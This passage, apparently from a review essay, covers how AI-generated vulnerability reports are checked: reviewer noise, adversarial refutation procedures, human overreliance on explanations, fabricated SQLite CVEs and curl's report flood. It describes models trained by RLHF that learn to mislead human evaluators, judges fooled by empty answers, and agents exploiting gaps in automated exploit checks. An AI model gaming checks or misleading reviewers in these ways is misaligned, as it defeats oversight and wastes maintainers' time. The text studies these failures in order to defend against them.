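More reviewing can make results worse. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a second March 2026 paper, tested a reviewer that put questions to a separate session playing the author, then reviewed the text again with the answers. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but false reports rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per text, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. (These scores are higher than those in the table because the matching program was more lenient.) The second round produced about nine new false reports for every new real error it found.

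According to Song, this happens because the reviewer has already reported the easy errors, and pressure to find more leads it to invent some. Reviewers also shifted from reviewing the text to reviewing the conversation. In one pilot case, three of four new findings criticised the author's answers.

Independent reviews followed by a vote did better. When Song counted only errors that at least two of three reviews had reported, F1 was 0.393, the highest in the study. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern in maths. A majority vote over nine independent answers was 88.2% accurate, compared with 83.0% for nine answers from copies of a model that debated each other.

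These reviewers were searching a text for errors, so pressure to produce results led them to report errors that weren't there. If a reviewer judges one finding at a time and is told to find fault, the same pressure could lead it to reject true findings.

Another option is to use a different model for the second review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) combined one fresh-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 with one by GPT-5.4. Together they found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and that difference could be due to chance. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews only because GPT-5.4 is better at reviewing these texts.

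Different models also share many mistakes. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. A second model can also introduce new errors. In Song's experiment, some reviewers wrongly reported that features or tools mentioned in the text did not exist, possibly because their training data did not cover them.

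### What checkers throw away

Most of these studies measured how many errors a reviewer finds, not how many real problems a checker dismisses. Xiong and Zhang had agents check alerts from static-analysis tools, and counted both the false alarms and the real problems that the agents dismissed. They combined three agent programs with three models, gave each agent the alert and access to the code, and told it to decide whether the vulnerability was real.

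On the OWASP benchmark of small Java programs, the tools raised alarms on 98.3% of the safe cases. The best combination, the SWE-agent program with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 (22.3%) of 1,411 programs with real weaknesses.

The losses depended heavily on the type of weakness. The agent dismissed about 1% of database injection flaws and 2% of command injection flaws, where an attacker's input travels to a dangerous operation. But it dismissed 77% of weak cryptography flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws (outdated methods of computing digital fingerprints). These have no such path to trace, and the agent often treated them as departures from good practice. Requiring a complete exploit path for every finding could cause similar losses.

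A second test used 50 alerts from real Java projects. The table shows the results for OpenHands, another agent program.

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages, which imply that two of GPT-5's results are missing. GPT-5 removed the most false alarms, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. It still dismissed more than half of them when it worked without an agent program, so the model, rather than the software around it, was probably the main cause. The sample is small, and one person labelled nearly all of it.

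Access to the code can also distract a checker from the claim. On the OWASP benchmark, Xiong and Zhang found 145 safe cases that DeepSeek Chat judged correctly from a single prompt but wrongly called vulnerable when it worked as an agent. As an agent, it often looked for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much, and counted them as support for the original alert. A checker therefore needs instructions to judge only the finding it was given and to report anything else separately.

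### Reviewers told to disprove the finding

A reviewer with a neutral instruction may be too willing to agree. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, cites work by Jain and colleagues in which model judges accepted 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Agarwal's remedy is to make some reviewers argue that the finding is false. The final version of the procedure works as follows:

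1. Several agents, the "hunters", search different parts of a program. For each candidate vulnerability, the hunter must also explain why it might not be exploitable.
2. One agent argues that the candidate is real and develops an exploit path. Two others try to refute it by attacking its reachability, preconditions and plausible triggers. These two see only the claim, not the supporting argument. The candidate fails if either of them produces a refutation based on the code.
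3. Survivors face two supporters and three opponents. One opponent sees all the earlier analysis, one sees only the claim, and one, a more capable model, sees a selective summary.
4. An agent tests the candidate by running something, and other agents challenge its severity score.
5. A model from a different company reviews a short summary and the places in the code where the attack would begin.

An opponent that sees the full analysis can attack its individual steps, while one that sees only the claim has to work out the path again and may notice that it does not exist. The first step, in which the hunter must state the case against its own finding, is itself a justification requirement.

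Over 31 days, Agarwal applied versions of this procedure to seven targets, including encryption libraries and compilers. The reviewers dropped about 135 of some 171 candidates (79%). In the two campaigns that used the finished procedure, they dropped 25 of 30 (83%). The work led to the discovery of four vulnerabilities that have CVE numbers, eight accepted security-related fixes without CVE numbers, and corrections to the C++ language standard.

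The opponents also lowered the severity score in eight of nine measured cases. That fits the evidence that agents tend to overstate severity, but it does not show that the new scores were right, because opponents whose job is to attack a score will usually lower it.

The last step removed about five candidates that had passed every earlier step. In the campaign on libfuse, software for building file systems, a model from another company also found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the original model's family had approved.

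### Ten reviewers and a flaw that did not exist

In an early campaign that used more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a vulnerability that did not exist and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10. One of those reviewers ran on a more capable model.

The supposed flaw concerned CMS, a format for encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a one-time key, adds filler bytes in a fixed pattern (padding) to that key, then encrypts the padded key for the recipient.

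In a Bleichenbacher attack, the attacker intercepts a message, alters the encrypted key many times and sends each version to the recipient's system. Some altered versions decrypt to something with valid padding. If the system responds differently to those, each response gives the attacker a small clue, and enough clues let the attacker recover the original secret. The attack works only if the attacker can tell valid padding from invalid padding.

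The agents believed that OpenSSL's responses revealed whether the padding was valid. They assumed that valid padding meant the system had recovered the correct one-time key, so the message would decrypt successfully. This is true of the original message, but an altered version with valid padding contains a different, wrong key. When the system tries that key, the message fails its integrity check, and the attacker sees the same failure as with invalid padding.

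Another instance of the model, without the earlier conversation, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the finding. None of the reviewers had run this test. They had checked the argument, but they shared its false assumption, and every later step followed from it.

This failure happened under an earlier version of the procedure, and Agarwal then made testing compulsory. A later OpenSSL campaign under the new rule found a real vulnerability, which received a CVE number. Tests can also mislead if the proof of concept measures the wrong thing.

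### A real bug that every reviewer rejected

The opposite error occurred with lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices. An agent found an integer overflow in the CubeSize function, meaning that a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it and the program continues with a wrong value. The reviewers unanimously advised against reporting the bug because the smallest known file that triggered it was 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver a file that large.

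Agarwal overrode them and asked another agent to search instead for other combinations of dimensions that would cause the overflow. It found one that needed a file of only 4.8 kilobytes. The bug received the identifier CVE-2026-41254.

The reviewers had correctly described a precondition of the known attack but treated it as a precondition of the bug. This mistake is easy to make when an agent has to state one exploit path and its conditions. If an opponent shows that this path is impractical, the finding looks refuted, even though nobody has looked for another path. An opponent's verdict should therefore distinguish "this path does not work" from "the bug does not exist".

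We know about this case only because a person reopened it. Agarwal did not measure recall or check how many of the other dropped candidates were real, so the 79% measures how often candidates were rejected, not how often the rejections were correct. Galea Curmi and Wilde did audit findings that models had dropped in a second session, and more than half proved true.

The study has other limits. One person with security expertise ran every campaign, changed the procedure as problems appeared, and assigned earlier rejections to the final stages in retrospect. Agarwal did not test the procedure with each part removed in turn, so the opponents, fresh sessions, second model and tests may have mattered more or less than the description suggests. The choice of target clearly mattered, since about 15 agents found two vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in libfuse, while more than 80 found none in Chrome.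 The paper also cites Song's comparison of fresh and same-session review as support, but Song has since withdrawn the result it uses.

### What makes a check informative

The OpenSSL case shows why the number of reviewers can be a poor guide to whether a finding is true. Suppose that each of ten reviewers accepts a false finding 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will accept about one false finding in ten million. If the errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance can stay close to 20%, and the other nine reviewers add almost nothing. A fresh session removes the assumptions in the earlier conversation, and a different model may remove some that come from training, but neither guarantees that the errors are independent.

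New evidence can disprove a shared assumption, as the OpenSSL test did. Xiong and Zhang also tested the value of new evidence, using 50 alerts from recent C and C++ code. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed only one real problem. The model alone, working from a single prompt, recognised 8 of the 22, and giving it every file the agent had opened did not raise that number.

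So the benefit came from searching as well as from having the right files. An agent that searches can use each answer to choose its next question. In one case, the agent followed a supposedly unused variable from its declaration to a line where the program used it. However, most of the cases that the agent got wrong only when limited to a single step were alerts of this simple kind, so the size of the effect may be different for complicated vulnerabilities.

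The checker's instructions also need to give a wrong rejection some cost. Let p be the probability that a finding is real, M the cost of losing a real problem and F the cost of making a person read a false report. Dropping the finding makes sense only if the expected loss is smaller than the expected saving:

p × M < (1 − p) × F, or p < F / (F + M)

If losing a real problem is ten times as bad as reading a false report, the checker should drop a finding only when the chance that it is real is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the checker is told to disprove findings and isn't penalized for rejecting real ones, losing a real problem in effect counts for nothing, so any doubt is enough to reject a finding.

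If any one opponent can reject a finding, adding opponents causes more real bugs to be rejected. If each of five opponents wrongly refutes a real bug 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, only 59% of real bugs will survive all five. Independence makes it less likely that all five will be wrong about the same bug, but under this rule one mistake is enough to reject it.

Agarwal's procedure partly offsets this by having some agents argue for the finding. Agarwal also suggests sending unanimously rejected findings to a new agent whose task is to confirm them, but has not tested the idea. With any design, a team that never looks at its rejected findings cannot know how many of them were correct. It could estimate the number by having people review a random sample.

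## Are readers and automated judges misled by a well-written justification?

Developers, employees who sort incoming reports and other models often have to decide what to do about a finding with only the written report and a few minutes. A justification helps them if it makes true findings more convincing than false ones. If it makes both more convincing, they will accept more reports, including fabricated ones.

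### Explanations make people agree more

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. An AI suggested an answer to each question, and its accuracy was about the same as the workers'. Some workers saw only the suggestion and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the LSAT questions. About 100 people completed the task in each condition.

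The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, workers were right 89% of the time without them and 88% with them. Explanations made workers more accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. For the LSAT, the researchers had prepared a supporting argument for every option, so even a wrong suggestion came with a reasonable-sounding argument. On book reviews, however, explanations helped workers even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less.

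*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect. In the study, 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judged whether 20 difficult claims about facts on Wikipedia were true. The table shows how often three of the groups were right.

| What readers saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
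|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

The explanations saved time and were as useful as the passages on average. But when an explanation was wrong, readers did worse than if they had seen no evidence. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they did not notice the difference. ChatGPT alone was right about 78% of the claims, so readers would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

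### What if readers cannot check the answer?

An employee who sorts vulnerability reports may understand the vocabulary but lack the time or skill to trace the code. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people in a similar position. High school graduates saw problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, with answers from the DeepSeek R1 model. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

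| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

In the table, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about four. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers but left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that both increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

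Readers judged answers less accurately when they found the model's full reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgements, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Readers also rated the one-sided argument highest for showing how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. A reviewer's feeling that a report explains a problem well is therefore poor evidence that the problem exists.

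### Arguments for and against

In that experiment, wrong answers were accepted least often when both sides were shown, and right answers were still accepted more often than when the answer was shown alone. Si and colleagues also found that readers were less likely to follow a wrong explanation when they saw arguments for and against a claim. But these readers were no more accurate overall than those who had the Wikipedia passages.

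One reason may be that a model told to argue against a claim will do so even if the claim is true. Si and colleagues give the example of a true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that the claim was contradicted by Neptune having 14 known moons. An agent filling in a field for "reasons why this finding may be false" could write equally empty objections to real vulnerabilities.

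*Confirmation bias* (2025) gives further reason for caution because it found no evidence that people who had used a model were more accurate than the model alone. Some participants discussed a question with GPT-3.5, an older model, and some of them also received its arguments for both possible answers. People moved less strongly toward the model's guess when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect bad arguments.

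### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The best evidence that explanations can reduce mistaken trust comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across its five studies, 731 people had to work out which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the maze also showed the AI's path as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

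In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no clear effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced these errors. Following a line and looking for a crossed wall takes much less work than solving a maze of that size. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because readers had to match every word to the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task.

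A long prose account of an exploit path is like the list of directions. A short list of steps, each linked to the line of code it describes, is closer to the highlighted path. But a fabricated finding may have no visible fault, unlike a wrong path in these mazes, which always crossed a visible wall. In the false report about the download page, the error is in the helper function, which the report never mentions. Links to the code would make the stated steps easy to check, but they wouldn't lead the reader to the missing step.

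*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself, so readers could lose a useful warning sign if an agent writes more consistent reports.

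Explanations helped most in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which also used LSAT questions. People were right 72.5% of the time when they saw a language model's explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. People who saw the language model's explanation also overruled wrong predictions more often than any other group, but still less than half the time. The improvement may be so large because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. A vulnerability report rarely does, since the deciding line of code may be in a file the report does not quote.

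### Training a model to win approval

The models in these experiments had not been trained on readers' reactions to their explanations. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns to produce answers that people approve of. In the usual form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

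Wen and colleagues applied this to two small models. One answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. They had too few human ratings of the programs, so they rewarded that model for passing the two simplest tests, which gave results similar to those of human evaluators. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The table shows how often these people accepted wrong output.

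| Task | Reward during training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct output barely changed. After training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

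The programming result matters most here because the students could write their own tests and run the code. They usually wrote three to five tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them all. These programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on the tests. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

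The models had 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the problem arises in the same way whatever the model's size. If a company trains a scanning agent on whether reviewers accept its reports, it rewards justifications that look right to a busy reviewer. Wen and colleagues also rewarded some models for actual correctness, and these misled people far less often. The closest equivalent for a scanning agent would be to reward findings that someone has reproduced.

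### Judges that accept an empty answer

LLM judges can also be misled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. Some accepted answers that contained only a punctuation mark. Phrases that usually introduce reasoning, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", often worked even better, although no reasoning followed. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such weaknesses, reports that when researchers used a judge of this kind to train another model, the model learned to write almost nothing except an opening phrase like this, because the judge rewarded it.

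Developers can reduce this weakness by training the judge on examples of the trick. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), an ordinary judge wrongly accepted an average of 655 answers during a training run on maths problems, and in one run it approved empty answers. A judge with this extra training wrongly accepted an average of 42, or 94% fewer.

The remaining errors, which are the ones that matter for security reports, contained coherent but incorrect mathematics. In one example, a model computing the sine of 600 degrees correctly reduced the angle to 240 degrees but placed it in the wrong quarter of the circle and reached a wrong answer. The judge accepted the solution even though it had the right answer for comparison. A judge of vulnerability reports usually has no reference solution, so it may depend even more on how well the argument reads. Hu and colleagues' free-form judge likewise passed most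 of the explanations in which program-based checks had found an error.

None of these experiments tested a current model with access to a code repository. They support the narrower conclusion that extra training can teach a judge to reject text with no reasoning in it without making the judge good at rejecting plausible but wrong reasoning.

### Invented vulnerabilities in the official database

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability advisories, many of them for SQLite, a database program built into many phones, browsers and other products. The advisories included the details an agent would have to give under a justification requirement, such as the affected version, the faulty function, the steps that led to the error and a proof of concept. They received CVE numbers, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated some of them critical.

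Afek Berger of the security company JFrog checked six of the SQLite records against the source code and ran each proof of concept. All six were for alleged use-after-free bugs. The table is based on Berger (2026), *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*.

| CVE number | Severity score | What the advisory cited | What the code showed | Proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | A function in version 3.41.0 | SQLite added the function in 2025, in a later version | Ran normally |
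| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | A fix in version 3.51.3 | That version did not change the file | Invalid command |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Two faulty lines | One is a comment, the other an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | A function in version 3.41.0 | SQLite added the function later | Stopped at malformed data |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Lines 3555 and 3575 of a file | The file has 2,706 lines | Stopped at malformed data |
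| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | A pointer used after deletion | The code clears the pointer at once | Ran normally |

JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories were fabricated and one described a real bug. The evidence that a language model wrote them is weaker than the evidence that they were fabricated, because it relies partly on a result from GPTZero, a program that tries to detect AI text.

Nobody in the official process had to reproduce the bugs. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most others who assign CVE numbers for other people's software work on an "honor system". They trust the requester because they often lack the money, software or details to check the claim. SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, confirmed that MITRE had not contacted the developers. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) also complained that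 MITRE demands evidence to remove a record but not to create one. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, scored one of the invented bugs 10.0 and then lowered it to 7.6, still treating it as a serious flaw.

However, the false details also made the advisories easy to refute once somebody looked. On 28 July, Nair (2026) opened an entry in Red Hat's public bug tracker for the record that cited lines 3555 and 3575. Less than five hours later, a commenter called that record and another "completely bogus". The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had given many of the records to Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July. As the testability hypothesis predicts, the specific fields did not prevent fabrication, but they gave careful readers details to check.

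### A conference talk

A similar failure happened at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, in August 2025. A talk presented several claimed vulnerabilities in eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. The 45 slides looked credible, and the audience received them well. The Stack (2025) reports that Alexander Peslyak, founder of the security project Openwall, later examined the issues that the speaker had reported to Openwall and shown in the talk, and found that none was a real security problem.

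One reason was that since about 2022, Linux systems have by default allowed only highly privileged users to load eBPF programs, so ordinary users could not have reached these bugs even if they had existed. Peslyak also noticed that some severity scores did not match their labels. The speaker had reported 11 issues at once, while the slides listed only three earlier CVEs for eBPF. Peslyak took these as signs of AI use, but did not know whether the speaker had intended to deceive anyone. The speaker did not respond to The Stack. According to a source at the conference, the speaker had promised to release code that matched the talk.

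The people who select talks often decide before the slides exist, so they could not have caught most of this. Peslyak also said that of 59 reports sent to an Openwall mailing list that year, only two or three were AI-generated and a waste of time.

### curl, from invented bugs to exaggerated ones

The curl project has the longest public record of how AI-written reports affect the people who receive them. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a February 2026 talk in which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the worst period. In May 2025, somebody reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test environment and output from a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it runs). But the function it identified as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger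 output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted "far too much time" on it.

The curl project tried adding a field to its form in which reporters had to declare any use of AI. Three or four people answered honestly, and then reporters stopped admitting it. Before AI, about one report in six described a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. In one December week, curl received twelve reports through the platform HackerOne and confirmed none of them. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, wrote that it felt as if there had been time for nothing else. The project had paid between $500 and $10,000 for each real vulnerability, and it stopped offering these rewards at the end of January 2026.

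The curl project moved its security reports to GitHub, decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). By April, invented reports were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, about the level before the flood of invented reports, although nearly every reporter now used AI. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg replied on social media, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). Ending the rewards may also have helped, but early figures in February had suggested that it made little difference.

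The main problem now is the number of reports. Stenberg, quoted by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*, says curl received more than one a day in May, four to five times the rate of 2024. The maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports, and since 26 October they have handled less serious reports in public so that others can help.

A batch from November shows which errors remain. Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a written report and a way to reproduce it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg gives the team's verdicts:

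- Five were vulnerabilities.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not even bugs.
- One had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 40 (89%) were false if every report not confirmed as a vulnerability counts as false, but only four (9%) were if the problem must not exist at all. Most of the reports were therefore inflated rather than fabricated. The team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed. The same service had also found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg called that report and its reproducer "awesome".

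### Seconds to write, hours to refute

A model can write a page of justification in seconds. Berger points out in The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* that checking it takes no less work than before, because somebody still has to read the source code, build the right version and run the proof of concept. Before language models, a convincing report also took hours to write, so few people sent one without a reason to believe it.

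Even a simple mistake can take expert attention to refute. Seth Larson, who handles security reports for several Python projects, gives an example in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (Gooding, 2025). A tool warned that the library urllib3 used SSLv2, an insecure old protocol, when the code it flagged was turning SSLv2 off. The security researcher Harry Sintonen adds that some organisations pay for false reports because this costs less than an expert analysis. These payments reward people for sending more false reports.

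If checking a report takes t hours and a share v of the reports are real, a project spends t / v hours for each real vulnerability. If t is two hours, the project spends 12 hours per vulnerability when one report in six is real, and 50 hours when one in 25 is. curl's recovery brought the figure back to about 13 hours, but the project received twice as many reports as in 2025, so its total workload still doubled.

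A justification can save readers time if its fields let them reject a false report early. Checking whether a file has 3,555 lines takes seconds. Checking a general statement such as "attackers may be able to bypass validation" could take all day, because the reader has to examine every way in which it might be true. Longer reports also take more time to check, and Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines. Stenberg's guide for reporters asks for a first paragraph, written by a human, that explains the problem and its harm in a few sentences. According to the guide, people who can't write that paragraph don't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. This requirement moves a little of the work back to the sender, who has to understand the finding before a maintainer spends time on it.

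## What can be checked by running something?

Most of the checks described so far end with a person or a model reading an argument and deciding whether to believe it. For some findings, a program can instead carry out the attack and record what happens, as in the OpenSSL test that overturned ten reviewers' judgment. The result then depends much more on how the software behaves than on how the agent describes it. Such tests take work to set up, but they can make far fewer mistakes than a reader, which matters when most candidate findings are false.

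### When real problems are rare

Suppose an agent flags 20,000 suspicious places in a codebase, of which 100 are real vulnerabilities and 19,900 are false alarms. If a reviewer accepts 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, the accepted list contains 90 real vulnerabilities and 995 false alarms, so only about 8% of it is real.

In general, let r be the share of candidates that are real, s the share of real candidates that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of false candidates that the reviewer accepts. The share of accepted findings that are real is

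r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

| Real candidates accepted | False candidates accepted | Accepted list | Share of list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 real, 995 false | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 real, 995 false | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 real, 199 false | 31% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 real, 20 false | 82% |

Catching every real vulnerability would barely increase the share of the list that is real, but if the reviewer accepted only 0.1% of false candidates, most of the list would be real. Persuasive justifications could lead reviewers to accept more false candidates. If that rate rose from 5% to 10%, only about 4% of the list would be real.

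Dolan-Gavitt made the same point using the example of a medical test in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test is 99% accurate, only about 1% of people who test positive have the disease.

The problem is much smaller when more of the candidates are real. If half are real, a reviewer who accepts 90% of real ones and 5% of false ones produces a list that is 95% real. The calculation therefore matters most for raw candidates early in a scan, and less for final reports from agents whose findings are mostly true.

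### Secrets that only a real attack could reveal

Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, a company that sells a system for finding vulnerabilities with AI agents. The talk recommends deterministic validation, in which the agent must supply evidence and ordinary code, without any AI, checks it. The simplest evidence is a planted secret. On the file-download page, it would work as follows:

1. The tester puts a long random string in a file outside the manuals folder, where no visitor should be able to read it.
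2. The agent attacks the page without knowing the string.
3. The agent submits what it found.
4. A short program compares the submission with the string.

If the page's helper function blocks the attack, the agent can't supply the string, however good its written exploit path is. Testers can also plant secrets in a database, on an internal web server or in another user's private profile. XBOW found a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project management program, after planting secrets by hand.

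Planting a secret requires control of the target. Without it, the tester can ask for evidence that a program can replay. For instance, an agent that claims a visitor's input can become a command to the site's database has to supply two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and another for five. The checking program sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a similar check on the email and calendar server Z-Push, where the system reported a suspected flaw only after the delays proved consistent and reproducible.

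Letting an agent run commands is not enough to prevent false findings. Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that appeared to have read a server's password file but, because of a mistake in its command, had read the one on its own machine. The output was genuine, but a secret planted on the server would have exposed the error.

The checking program can also have gaps, and the talk describes three that agents exploited. One program visited a link and looked for a pop-up message as a sign that an attacker could run code on the target's web page. The team had forgotten to check the type of link, so an agent submitted one that contained the pop-up code itself and would have worked even if the target had no flaw. In another case, the team had turned off a browser protection that keeps websites separate, and the model used this to rewrite the browser's history. In the third, the check accepted a message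 in the browser's log as evidence. Dolan-Gavitt considers planted secrets more robust because a long random string is hard to guess.

The choice of evidence also affects how many real problems the check misses. To confirm that an attacker can read files, a tester could require either a single request that returns the server's password file or a script that returns any file the tester names. According to the talk, the single request lets more false findings through, while the script misses more real ones. For example, a flaw that exposes only some files would fail the script test.

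XBOW used these methods on ready-made web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of software packages. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers, and had about 650 more issues waiting. These figures do not include a false-report rate, and despite the talk's title, Dolan-Gavitt says that some false positives remain. For instance, many home storage programs are designed to let their users read any file, so being able to do so is not a vulnerability.

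The company argues in its article that validation must stay outside the model, however smart the model becomes. Dolan-Gavitt is less certain and says models may eventually be able to validate their own findings. Either way, a separate check protects against an agent that misreads or misreports its own test. A talk abstract in the conference programme of OWASP (2026), a software security foundation, proposes a similar rule: an exploit must change something observable on the target's side, and something other than the attacking agent must confirm the change. This rule doesn't suit the download page, where an attacker can read a file without changing anything, but a planted secret works there.

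### Reproducing a bug in a sandbox

For bugs that make a program misuse memory, the usual test runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a failure can't harm anything else. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes such a test:

1. The agent submits an input that should trigger the bug.
2. A server copies the input into a fresh sandbox with no network access and with limits on time and memory. It runs a version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory use as it happens.
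3. The server tells the agent only whether the input triggered an error and how many distinct crashes it has found so far.
4. After the session, a separate program replays every saved input and counts only those that cause a crash again.

The fresh sandbox keeps leftovers from earlier attempts from affecting the result. The last step removes crashes that happened only once and means the agent doesn't do the final count. Runs that merely take too long or fail to release memory don't count.

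The crash must also match the claim. Otherwise, an agent could invent a bug in one function and "confirm" it by crashing another. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) therefore accepts a crash only if the list of functions running at that moment connects it to the reported target.

### The vulnerable version and the fixed one

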